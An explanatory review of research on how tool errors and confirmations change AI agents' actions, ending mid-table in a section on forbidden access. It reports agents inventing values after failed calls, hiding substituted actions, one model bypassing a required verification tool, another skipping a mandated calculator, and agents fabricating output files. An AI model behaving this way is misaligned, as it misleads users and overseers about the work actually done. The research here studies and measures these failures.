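# How tool errors, warnings and confirmations change what AI agents choose to do

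## What tool friction is, and when changing course is a mistake

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, software carries the action out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents can book travel, edit code, search databases and fill shopping baskets. They act through tools, which are ordinary software such as a search service, a file editor or a payment system. A server may time out, a form may reject a date, a program may be missing, or a dialogue box may require confirmation. The agent then has to decide what to do next, and sometimes it drops what its user wanted and does something easier.

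The loop goes back to ReAct, a 2023 design by Yao and colleagues that alternates written reasoning, actions and observations. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, still counts ReAct as the dominant design.

### How a failure reaches the model

Suppose a user asks for the weather in San Francisco. In the example from *Handle tool calls*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a weather tool and gives the city and the unit. The model cannot run anything itself, so the harness, the software around the model, runs the call and adds the tool result, "15 degrees", to the conversation. The model then reads the updated conversation and writes either another tool call or an answer.

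If the weather service is down, the tool result instead holds the line "ConnectionError: the weather service API is not available (HTTP 500)" and a flag that marks it as an error. The model cannot inspect the server or see whether other users have the same trouble. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the failure reaches the model only as text in its history. The model can then repeat the call, change its arguments, use another tool or answer in words. How an error is presented can therefore affect this choice separately from the fault behind it. Woo and colleagues found that the same message led to different actions depending on where it appeared in the conversation.

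The harness also decides which failures the model sees. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting models to tools. *Tools* (2026), part of its specification, separates protocol errors, such as a request for a tool that does not exist, from tool execution errors, such as a date in the wrong format. Under the standard, the harness should pass execution errors to the model but may withhold protocol errors.

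### Kinds of friction and kinds of error

Tool friction is any error, warning, confirmation, delay or extra step that makes one action harder than another without changing how well it would serve the user. An error reports that a call failed. A warning accompanies a successful call and flags a possible problem, as when an installer finishes but reports that one component is out of date. A confirmation is a request from the tool or harness for approval before an action takes effect. The Model Context Protocol recommends confirmations for sensitive operations so that a person can deny the call.

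Extra steps are work an agent must do before it can take the action it wants. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark with more than 300 tools in simulated applications, where sending a single chat message can require switching on a network accelerator, looking up the recipient's ID, unblocking the contact and obtaining a permission. These steps have no bearing on whether the message is worth sending. An error, however, gives some evidence about whether the action will work, and how much depends on the kind of error.

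Woo and colleagues sort errors by the response they call for:

- **Transient** errors, such as a dropped connection or a rate limit, usually clear without any change to the call. The agent should repeat it, where repeating is safe.
- **Fixable** errors name what has to change. The Model Context Protocol's sample reads "Invalid departure date: must be in the future", and the agent should correct the date and call again.
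- **Unrecoverable** errors leave the agent nothing to repair. If a data service demands an access token that the agent lacks, neither patience nor rewording will supply it, and the agent should stop and tell the user.

Many errors fit none of these. A missing file might call for another path, another command or a report to the user. Woo and colleagues class such cases as ambiguous, with no single correct response.

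The condition "where repeating is safe" matters because a timeout shows only that no reply came back, and a payment may have gone through anyway. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studies this dilemma, in which retrying can duplicate the action and holding back can leave the task undone. One safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. GPT-5.6 Luna reused a valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt described a spare key as an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it described the spare as a "Candidate recovery key", even though the guarantee was identical. Two sibling models got all 40 right. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a precaution that does not depend on how the model reads the prompt, in which the harness first checks whether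 the action has already taken effect and the agent retries only if it has not.

### Adaptation and loss of the goal

The intended action is the available action that best serves the goal the user gave. A substitution is another action the agent takes in its place, and it is silent if the agent does not tell the user.

Substitution is often the right thing to do. Someone who asked for a direct flight is better off with a connection than with an agent that keeps resubmitting a broken booking form. Substitution becomes a mistake when the agent departs further from the request than the evidence and the time and effort of retrying justify, or when it hides the switch. An agent may have good reason to book the connection and still wrong its user by reporting only that the trip is booked.

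*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) describes a case in which simple reminders pushed a coding agent off a sensible repair. The agent needed pytest, a missing program that runs Python tests. It installed pytest when left alone, but when the researchers added automatic reminders to reconsider after failures, it first tried to write alternative code and returned to the installation only after more failures. The missing program was fixable in both runs. This is only one case from a pilot study, but the comparison is clear.

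Some agents give up. Li and colleagues use the term "strategic defeatism" for runs in which a model treats a temporary error as permanent and explains, fluently and politely, why it cannot continue. They saw this most in OpenAI's GPT-5 models of 2025. GPT-5.1 completed 19% of their tasks and made an average of 2.6 valid tool calls per task, while human volunteers with the same tools completed 94% and made 10.1. We can't tell from the call counts alone how often the model gave up, but they fit the pattern that Li and colleagues describe in the trajectories, the full records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Anthropic's weather example shows a mild version, in which the sample reply to a failed call apologizes and suggests trying again later, without a second attempt first.

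Agents also sometimes persist when they should change course. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small language models became more likely to write a call after watching that exact call fail. With greedy decoding, which always picks the likeliest next word, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with none before the failure. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), agents kept querying a search tool after rating its results as useless. Since an agent can switch too early or too late, judging a switch requires some idea of how many retries were worth making.

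### How many retries are worth making

Take an intended action worth 10 to the user and an easy one worth 4. There is a 5% chance that the tool behind the intended action is broken and will always fail. Otherwise each call fails 20% of the time, independently of the others. The agent cannot tell which situation it is in. It sees only the errors, and each one makes the bad case more likely. By Bayes' rule, after *n* errors in a row,

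P(broken) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ⁿ)

A retry works if the tool is sound and the call succeeds, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − P(broken)). Success gives the user 10 instead of the 4 from the easy action, so the expected gain from a retry is six times that probability.

| Errors so far | Chance the tool is broken | Chance a retry works | Expected gain from a retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 3.8 |
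| 2 | 57% | 35% | 2.1 |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 0.6 |

If each retry uses up 1 unit of value, in time, money or the user's patience, only the first two retries are worth making. The agent should retry twice, take the easy action after the third error, and tell the user it did so. That message can follow the template in *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), which tests replies with four required fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. Here the agent would report that the original action failed three times, what it did instead, what the user loses as a result, and whether it makes sense to try again later.

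By comparison, an agent that switches after the first error collects 4. If it had followed the better rule from that point, it would have collected 7.2 on average, after deductions for retries. In 79% of such cases, the tool was working all along. After switching, the agent sees no sign of failure because it has stopped making the calls that might have failed.

Whether a switch is premature depends on the numbers. If the easy action were worth 9, the first retry would gain only 0.6, and switching at once would be correct. The same would be true if a retry carried a penalty of 4 because it might charge a card twice. A missing-permission error makes the chance that the tool is broken close to 100% after the first attempt. So nobody can call a switch premature from the trajectory alone. They also need at least a rough estimate of what the two actions were worth, the penalty for a retry, and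 how likely the tool was to be broken given the error.

The reasoning here also depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models invented recurring tasks, each with two interchangeable tools and a log of past runs. One tool had succeeded in 80 to 93% of its runs and the other in 50 to 70%, so one more failure could not reverse their ranking. The better tool then failed once by chance, and the model had to name the tool it would try first on the next run. With an irrelevant note in memory, the models chose the worse tool 0.4% of the time. With a lesson the same model had written from that one failure, they chose it 11.6% of the time. This second rate varied widely among models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39% of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

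Whether these choices were errors depends on the log. When the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, the lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points, and those choices were plainly wrong. When the log left this unclear, the effect was about 18 points. In that case a recent failure could indicate a current fault, and Nakayashiki counts the choices only as departures from the record. Much of what looks like overreaction to an error may be a defensible guess by an agent that wasn't given enough information about its situation.

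### Choice shift, and why the loss is hard to see

Choice shift is the change, in percentage points, in how often the agent takes the intended action when friction is added and all else is held equal. In the retry example, an agent with a perfectly reliable tool always ends on the intended action. With the unreliable tool, an agent that retries twice ends on the easy action in about 6% of runs, a choice shift of −6 points, and an agent that switches after the first error does so in 24%, a shift of −24 points. Of the second agent's 24 points, 6 are adaptation that any sensible agent would make, and the other 18 are loss of the goal. Choice shift measures only the total change, so establishing how much of it was a mistake takes a separate argument.

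In daily use, people see one run that ends normally and never see how it would have gone without friction. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) classified what agents did immediately after 1,302 failed calls. The faults changed which tool the agents called next but had no detectable effect on how many calls they made. In OpenAI's agent stack, one of the three studied, the agent made no further tool calls after 49% of the failures, and the run completed. Such a run has the same completion status whether the agent reports the problem honestly or gives an answer that hides it.

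Agents are fairly honest about failures that tools report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool reported an error, the model asserted a value it had not received in at most 1.2% of cases. When the tool reported success but did not return the value, the rate reached 45% under a deployment-style prompt. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found a similar gap in whether agents notice a fault. These findings are only partly reassuring about substitution, because an agent that switched to an easier action usually has a real result from a working tool. It can describe that result accurately and never mention the action it dropped.

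In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models tasks that contained a reason to refuse or ask, such as the failure of a critical tool, conflicting evidence or a missing detail. In about 20% of these runs the agent delivered a confidently wrong result, and in another 18% it halted without telling the user why. When the reason appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures came after the agent had read it in a tool result. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed a required verification tool by using a different tool.

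Automatic scoring can miss this too, since many benchmarks check only the final state. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined runs that a customer-service benchmark had passed and found that 27 to 78% of them, depending on the model and the domain, concealed a violation of policy, of the user's stated wishes or of the facts. The grader was GPT-5, one of the three models tested, so it also judged its own runs. Many of the violations have nothing to do with friction, so the figures are better evidence about the scoring than about substitution. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) gives a closer example, in which the rules required the agent to use a calculator tool for arithmetic, but in 11 instances it did the sum in its own text. The benchmark can still score such a run as correct if the final database entry is right, and the only trace of the substitution is the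 tool call missing from the trajectory.

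## What agents do when tools are made to fail on purpose

When an agent settles for an easier action, its record often looks normal, so researchers have started making tools fail on purpose to see what the agent does next. Engineers have long used this method, called fault injection, to test conventional software. With agents, it usually takes a layer of code between the model and its tools that lets most calls through but returns an error, an empty result or a wrong value at a chosen point. The model cannot tell an injected fault from a real one. Because researchers choose the fault, they know exactly what broke. They can also make sure the agent still has a way to reach the goal, and can run the same task with working tools for comparison.

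### Error messages and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, an experiment from October 2026, measured separately whether agents noticed a fault, whether they changed their next action and whether they still finished the task. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated file systems, trading accounts, travel bookings and cars. Each task is a conversation with several requests, typically five. In most runs, one tool call went wrong in one of four ways:

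- The call returned a timeout error.
- The tool disappeared, and the call returned a message that it was unavailable.
- The call failed because of an unknown argument, as happens when an update renames a parameter.
- The call succeeded but returned a corrupted value, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60% or a list with an item missing.

A corrupted value has the same type and shape as the real one, so nothing marks it as wrong. Six models made 1,920 runs, some without an injected fault. Two models came from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. One was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it acts, and the other was an ordinary model.

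Another language model judged whether the agent had noticed the fault by reading the call, the result and the agent's next words, with no indication of whether a fault had occurred. By this measure, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a corrupted value and 26.8% of runs where the call had worked properly. If agents raised false alarms at that last rate on corrupted values too, they detected only about 44% of them.

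Agents detected the three kinds of error message at nearly the same rate, between 91.2% and 91.6%, although each kind calls for a different response. Spotting a corrupted value takes some knowledge of the task, for instance that a fuel level cannot exceed the tank's capacity. Telling one pair of models to check every result against what they expected made no detectable difference.

Agents rarely overlook a reported error, so when an agent drops its intended action after an error message, it most likely did so by choice, knowing that the call had failed.

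The reasoning models detected fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9 percentage points, but changed their next action more often, by 10 points. Both gaps were widest in the Qwen pair. The two groups recovered about equally often. Changing the next action more often is not necessarily better, because repeating the same call is often sensible after a timeout, and the experiment counts that as no change.

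### Why only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery

In this experiment, a run counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Models do not act identically every time, so even two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate for a completely harmless fault would therefore be about 63%, not 100%.

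| Fault | Runs that recovered | Extra steps | Runs with three or more calls in a row to one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 0.0 | not measured |
| Timeout | 59.6% | 0.5 | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% | 1.5 | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% | 1.9 | 17.6% |
| Corrupted value | 60.4% | 0.6 | 22.2% |

After a timeout the agent can repeat the call, and after a parameter is renamed it can correct the argument. Either repair takes about two extra steps. A corrupted value often leaves the environment unchanged because the agent only reads it. The user may still get a wrong answer, which comparing end states does not detect. The agent can't make similar repairs when a tool is missing, and the experiment removed one that appears in the benchmark's own solution, so the agent probably needed it.

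The stated explanation for the drop is that no retry can bring back a missing tool, but according to the methods section, every fault fires once and later calls behave normally. It is therefore unclear whether a second call would have worked. If so, some agents missed the goal because they believed a false message. That would be a reasonable mistake, since a report that a tool is unavailable gives little reason to try it again.

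An agent that loses an essential tool is right to stop and explain the problem to its user, but the end-state comparison counts that run as a failure. So on either reading, the 23-point drop does not measure how often agents wrongly abandoned a goal.

Agents seldom got stuck repeating an identical call, which happened in fewer than 2% of runs with a fault. They often called one tool several times in a row, but mostly with different arguments. These streaks were least common after a tool turned out to be missing, which is how a sensible agent would behave. There is no rate of streaks in fault-free runs for comparison, and an agent in those runs may have good reason to call one tool several times, for example to delete several files.

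Silent faults can do more harm in other tasks. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* describes ToolMaze, a benchmark whose tasks can be completed with different sequences of tool calls. The benchmark varies whether a fault produces an error message and whether it is temporary or permanent. Recovery fell most when a fault produced no message, because agents trusted the corrupted results and so had little reason to try another sequence.

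### How failed runs end

Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Function Calling*, looked at what agents do in runs that fail. Their benchmark, ToolBench-X, has 1,106 tasks, such as tracking an order or adding up the calories in a meal, each with a single correct answer. Tian and colleagues made the tools unreliable in five ways and kept at least one route to the correct answer open each time:

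- The documentation no longer matches how the tool works.
- The call reaches the tool with arguments missing or altered.
- The tool times out or crashes.
- The result arrives in an unexpected format.
- Several sources return incomplete or conflicting information.

Twelve models solved between 21% and 51% of the tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored 35 to 50 points higher when the tools worked, so the faults account for a large part of the failures.

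Agents handled unexpected formats best, with an average accuracy of 58%, compared with 33% for timeouts and crashes and 26% for altered calls. This is compatible with *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, where agents noticed error messages far more often than silent faults, because noticing a timeout is much easier than getting past one, and a result in an odd format still contains the right value, unlike a corrupted result.

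Tian and colleagues sorted the 8,130 failed runs by four signals: whether the run ended in a valid answer, whether the agent kept using tools after the first error, how many calls it made after that error, and the ratio of its total calls to the number of tools in the task. They split the runs at the median for the last two signals, which was three calls and a ratio of 1, respectively.

| Type of failure | What the agent did | Share of failed runs |
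|---|---|---|
| Ineffective continuation | Kept using tools intensively without recovering | 48.6% |
| Early abandonment | Stopped early or gave an invalid answer | 26.7% |
| Answer synthesis failure | Used the tools but drew the wrong final answer | 13.4% |
| Under-utilization | Used too few of the tools | 11.3% |

The measurements don't fully support these names. Splitting at the median puts roughly half the runs on the high side whatever the agents do, so the 48.6% is more useful for comparing models than as an absolute rate. The thresholds are also low. Most tasks have four tools, and an agent reaches both thresholds by calling each tool once, if three of those calls come after the first error. Many runs labeled "ineffective continuation" may therefore involve no repetition.

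Early abandonment is also ambiguous because the prompt limited agents to ten rounds and to one unguided retry of each failed tool. An agent that gave up on a tool after two failures may have been following these instructions.

After the first error, agents called the same tool again in 44 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and ended the run in fewer than 12%. How often a model retried was a poor guide to its accuracy. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, the most accurate model, and GPT-4o, one of the weaker ones, both retried often.

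Tian and colleagues think the agents' main problem is diagnosing faults. They gave five models a second chance at tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds without help raised overall accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short description of what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Their explanation is plausible, since an agent that misreads a fault can waste any number of retries. But the one-retry limit applied only to agents without hints, so part of the gain may come from being allowed to keep retrying.

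### Giving up after a passing glitch

Li and colleagues offer more direct evidence of agents giving up too early. Their benchmark of simulated applications, ComplexMCP, adds random temporary failures to 47 tasks, and their prompt sets no limit on retries. In one run, GPT-5.1 had to like a contact's latest post in a chat app. It found the contact and the post and made the right call, which returned "It appears there's a network issue, please try again." GPT-5.1 stopped without retrying and told the user that a network issue had prevented the action.

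In the reference solution, the agent calls a tool that speeds up the network and then repeats the original call, which succeeds. GPT-5.1 stopped instead. By the previous section's reasoning about retries, this was a mistake, because the error message included a recommendation to try again and repeating a like has almost no downside. GPT-5.1 was honest, though, so its user could ask again.

GPT-5.1 does tend to give up after tool errors, but this can't be the main reason for its low score. It averaged 0.31 failed calls and 0.02 malformed calls per task, so at most about a third of its runs contained any tool error, yet it failed in 81% of all its runs. More than half of its failures must therefore have happened without a tool error, assuming that temporary glitches count as failed calls, as the paper's definitions suggest.

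Gemini 3 Flash, the most successful model at 55%, behaved very differently in another trajectory. The user wanted to sell three holdings, and the first order failed with the message "Please enter the trading password first." The agent called the tool that waits for the user to enter the password, and then repeated the order. It did the same when the second and third orders failed. It then asked for the password before placing a fourth order. The agent still failed the task because it later made an unrelated mistake and booked a flight for the wrong passenger.

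### An engine that will not start

*Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that responded differently to the same error. The paper proposes preparing agents for unfamiliar tools by having a model first try the tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, then showing the agent short excerpts of the real results while it works. It compares this method with Play2Prompt, an earlier one that uses trial calls to improve the tools' documentation. Both agents apparently ran on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

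The task comes from the leaderboard that supplied the tasks for *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, but here nobody injected the error. The simulated car refuses to start unless certain conditions hold. The two runs went as follows:

1. Each agent called the tool that starts the engine.
2. Each received an error because the doors were unlocked.
3. The agent with the probing results locked the doors, pressed the brake pedal fully and started the engine. It went on to complete the task.
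4. The Play2Prompt agent moved on to the rest of the task with the engine off. It obtained valid results for only half of the task's requirements.

This error was fixable, and the error message identified what to fix. Locking the doors takes one call and is easy to undo, so it is hard to think of a drawback to retrying that would justify moving on. A report on only the remaining steps would omit that the engine was still off.

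We can't tell from this pair of runs whether the probing is why one agent succeeded. Mao and colleagues chose the example after seeing the outcomes, and the runs used different random seeds. Their method also never shows agents the errors from the sandbox, so the successful agent hadn't seen this one beforehand. Across all 800 tasks, the two methods were fairly close, at 49.8% for probing and 46.1% for Play2Prompt.

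In a second case, the smaller model Qwen3-8B gave up on starting the engine after an error about the brake, then navigated to a substitute destination. It is unclear from the published summary whether it told the user. After training on successful trajectories from the probing method, the model responded to a brake error by pressing the pedal fully, and it finished the task.

### Explicit errors, empty results and the effect of training

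A tool can also fail by returning nothing. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared empty results with explicit errors, using one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model used 12 tools to answer questions about places in Beijing, such as the distance between two addresses or the price of a ticket.

Lv and colleagues trained one version of a model by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates recordings of successful runs, and another by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts the tasks itself and is rewarded for correct answers. During testing, they disabled one tool at a time and left a substitute that could do the same job. The table gives each version's accuracy at the end of training, averaged over three disabled tools.

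| What the tool returned | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal result | 24.4% | 81.8% | 89.2% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Explicit error | 22.2% | 55.3% | 67.7% |
| Error that names the substitute | 23.1% | 57.3% | 89.1% |

These percentages cover all 880 test questions, including many that did not need the disabled tool, so performance on the questions that did need it suffered more than the percentages suggest.

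The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 5 points higher when a failed tool returned an explicit error instead of an empty result, while the fine-tuned model did no better. That gain was small compared with the 21 to 27 points that both trained versions lost when the tool failed. When the error named the substitute tool, the reinforcement-learning model did as well as it had with working tools. It could evidently use the substitute, but often failed to find it without help. In this experiment, the right response to an error was to switch tools.

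The fine-tuned model barely benefited even when the error named the substitute. Lv and colleagues report that it tended to treat the error as a successful result and continue with an invented value. They suggest this happened because the model was trained on runs in which every call worked, so it never had to check whether a call had failed.

Lv and colleagues also tested fatal errors, where no substitute existed and the agent should have stopped. The fine-tuned model gave an answer without mentioning the error. The reinforcement-learning model wrote that the tool seemed to be unavailable but still made up an answer. This seems to be because its training rewarded correct answers and proper formatting but never an honest refusal.

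Better training data can change this behaviour. When Lv and colleagues added runs with errors to the fine-tuning data, including examples of when to stop, the share of correct refusals after fatal errors rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* cites PALADIN, which raised agents' recovery rate from 24% to 90% by training them on injected errors.

Ordinary training can make a model slower to move on from a tool that has stopped working. Lv and colleagues scored how promptly an agent moved on from a tool that returned an error, with 1 as the best score. The untrained model averaged 0.57, the reinforcement-learning version 0.37 and the fine-tuned version 0.08, although both trained versions answered far more questions correctly than the untrained one. Training might also teach a model to avoid tools that sometimes fail if every failed call reduced the reward. The experiment can't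 settle this, because its reward has no penalty for failed calls.

### Which models give up and which carry on

The counts from Tian and colleagues allow a comparison across models. The last two columns give the share of each model's failed runs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Early abandonment | Ineffective continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 51% | 58% | 28% |
| GLM-5.1 | 42% | 48% | 39% |
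| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42% | 45% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 35% | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning | 42% | 31% | 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 22% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43% | 18% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 16% | 41% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 25% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 10% | 73% |
| Qwen3-30B | 40% | 5% | 79% |

Doubao, GLM-5.1 and Gemini mostly failed by stopping early, while Qwen3-30B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by continuing without success. Neither pattern is specific to weaker models. Doubao solved the most tasks but also abandoned the most runs, 312 out of 1,106. Most of those runs continued past the first error, since every model stopped there in fewer than 12% of cases.

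These habits vary across benchmarks, even within a model family, so they should not be read as fixed traits of the family. GPT-5.4 tended to continue after failures in ToolBench-X, while GPT-5.1 is the standard example of giving up in ComplexMCP. Gemini stopped early in ToolBench-X but persisted and recovered in the share-selling run. GPT-4o, which was tested in both ToolBench-X and ComplexMCP, looks persistent in the first but made only 3.9 valid calls per task in the second, well under half the human average. The benchmarks differ in their prompts, retry limits and task lengths, any of which could affect when an agent stops. The model versions also differ, and none of these experiments includes the strongest models of late 2026.

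Small changes in what a model reads can also affect whether it finishes a task. Mao and colleagues describe a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B that completed a task without excerpts from the sandbox, but with them it kept reading an empty file and never reached the next step.

Whether it is worse for an agent to give up too soon or to carry on carelessly depends on what its tools can do. An agent that only searches for information can keep trying with little risk, but one that places orders may do more harm by carrying on than by stopping. Li and colleagues counted unwanted changes, such as an extra item in a shopping order, relative to the number of changes each task required. GPT-5.1, which gave up most readily, had the lowest rate of any model, at 1.4%, partly because it did so little. Llama 3.1 8B, at the other extreme, averaged nearly 19 valid calls per task and another 13 that failed or were malformed,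 yet it completed only 9% of the tasks and had an unwanted-change rate of 15%. Persistence need not be careless, since the human volunteers completed nearly all the tasks with an unwanted-change rate of 0.8%, lower than any model's.

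## One error message, delivered in different ways, leads to different actions

Woo and colleagues kept the error and the advice fixed and varied where in the conversation the model read them, whereas the experiments in the previous section varied what went wrong. Software can move these messages before each turn without changing the model or its tools. If that alone changes what an agent does, some of what looks like giving up comes from how the harness presents the failure.

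### Five versions of the same failure

Woo and colleagues varied four things:

- Placement: the error stays in the tool result, or a note under the user's role restates it.
- Guidance: the model gets no advice, or one sentence that names the right response to this kind of error.
- History: the failed call and its result stay in the conversation, or the software deletes them.
- Turn structure: the note joins an existing message, or it opens a new user turn after the failure.

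Suppose a flight lookup fails because the service is briefly down. In the unchanged version, the model receives the user's question, its own call and the tool result "HTTP 503: Service Unavailable". The version that Woo and colleagues came to prefer keeps all of this and adds a message under the user's role: "Note from the tool runtime: the last attempt called flight_status with flight=KE081 and it failed with: HTTP 503: Service Unavailable. This is a temporary failure. Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The software writes this message, but the model receives it where a person's words would normally appear.

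| Version | Failed call and result | Added text |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Kept | None |
| Guidance in the result | Kept | Guidance at the end of the tool result |
| Replacement note | Removed | Note and guidance at the end of the user's earlier message |
| New turn | Kept | Note and guidance in a new user turn |
| Replacement in a new turn | Removed | Note and guidance in a new user turn |

The guidance in these conversations is always correct, so the versions that include it mostly test whether a model follows good advice. The first experiment also had a replacement note without guidance, which is a better test of the model's own judgement.

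### What the note changed

The first experiment used 60 invented scenarios with six read-only tools, such as lookups for parcels and hotel rooms. Each scenario had one transient, one fixable and one unrecoverable error. Woo and colleagues first tested six models and later added two with 32 billion parameters, which are the last two in the table.

| Model | Retried after a transient error: unchanged | Guidance in the result | Note without guidance | Stopped after an unrecoverable error: unchanged | Note without guidance | Note with guidance |
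|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12% | 23% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 33% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42% | 78% | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
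| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 55% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the error stayed in the tool result, five of the original six models retried in at most 37% of cases after a transient error. With a replacement note, the same five retried in at least 95% of cases, even without guidance. With guidance added, every model retried every time.

The five larger models other than Llama could evidently tell transient errors from unrecoverable ones. With only a note, they retried at least 92% of transient errors and stopped after at least 93% of unrecoverable ones. Yet they mostly failed to retry transient errors when the same error text was in the tool result. For the two smallest Qwen models, the note seems to have replaced a habit of stopping with a habit of calling, since without guidance they often called again after unrecoverable errors too. They may have done so because deleting the failed call makes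 the user's request look unanswered.

Qwen3-8B went from never retrying to always retrying when the same error message was delivered differently, although neither the fault nor the value of the action had changed. A change in an agent's choices measured in one harness may therefore not carry over to another.

### The model that would not stop

Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite problem of retrying almost everything. When Woo and colleagues let the runs continue for up to five turns, it kept calling the failed tool until the limit in 55 of 60 unrecoverable cases with the replacement note. Stronger wording had no effect, and the model stopped in 0 of 60 cases even with "Do not call any tool again." But it stopped in 59 of 60 when the failed exchange stayed in the conversation and a new user message followed.

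Both the new turn and the record of the failed exchange were necessary for Llama-3.1-8B. In the second experiment, which used new scenarios, it stopped in 98% of unrecoverable cases with both, but in none when the software opened a new turn and deleted the failed exchange. The larger Llama-3.3-70B already stopped in 95% of cases with the unchanged conversation. The new turn raised this to 100%, while the replacement note reduced it to 2%.

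Across the 13 models in the second experiment, the new turn scored 3.9 points higher than the replacement note in the group with 3 to 35 billion parameters and 5.3 points higher in the group with 27 to 70 billion. Without Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the differences were −0.1 and −0.2. However, Llama-3.1-8B retried only 82% of transient errors with the new turn, compared with 100% with the replacement note. The new turn is a good default when the model isn't known in advance, but there is little reason to prefer it for most of these models.

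Results were much weaker in longer conversations. Woo and colleagues inserted errors at 30 points in six recorded sessions of Qwen Code, a coding agent, and had one model from each size group choose the next action. The smaller model chose correctly in 21% of cases with the unchanged conversation, 51% with the replacement note and 56% with the new turn. The larger model did so in 23%, 46% and 58%. Advice clearly helped a lot, but both models still chose wrongly in over 40% of cases when given correct advice. The advantage of the new turn over the replacement note is less certain. In the larger model, it shrinks from 12 points to 7 if replies that also made other calls don't count as correct.

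### Whole tasks, and the value of knowing the fault

In a third experiment, Woo and colleagues built the new turn into an inference engine, the software that runs a model. The engine had to detect and classify errors by itself. On explicit errors in ToolMaze, this change raised the pass rate by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

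| Models and version | No fault | Transient fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8B, unchanged | 61.0% | 2.7% | 48.3% |
| 7–8B, new turn | 60.0% | 28.3% | 51.0% |
| 32–70B, unchanged | 83.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
| 32–70B, new turn | 86.0% | 55.0% | 62.0% |

When a fault is permanent, ToolMaze counts a run as a pass if the agent reaches the broken tool and then calls no other tool. About half of the larger models' gain therefore came from stopping more often rather than finishing more tasks. The smaller models' gain came almost entirely from retrying.

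The new turn made no measurable difference (−1.1 and +0.5 points) on Loud/Quiet, the benchmark from *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*. The engine classed a missing tool as ambiguous and gave no advice. Correcting one step also may not change the final state of a task with several requests. The new turn probably had little room to improve recovery anyway, since timeouts had barely lowered it in the original experiment.

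Woo and colleagues also tested a harness that was given the exact fault they had injected. It beat the engine on ToolMaze by 16.8 and 18.5 points, even though it put its guidance in the tool result, where guidance had worked less well in the earlier experiments. The engine had only the error text to identify the fault. It gave correct guidance for 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors, wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. The wrong guidance always treated a permanent fault as transient, which encourages useless retries.

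An ordinary harness would not have perfect information either, so these figures are an upper limit on what better information could add. Still, the harness runs the tools and often has information that the text leaves out. Woo and colleagues suggest that the harness should label the fault and let the engine deliver the advice, but they did not test the two together.

### When access was forbidden

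The most direct evidence about silent substitution comes from a small test with Qwen Code. In each of six tasks, the agent had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and check it with tests. In one condition, the service always refused access because the agent had no token. The agent could not get the data honestly, so any result file had to be invented.

| Model and version | Reported the problem | Requests to the service | Wrote a result file |
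|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, unchanged | 67% | 7.7 | 33% |
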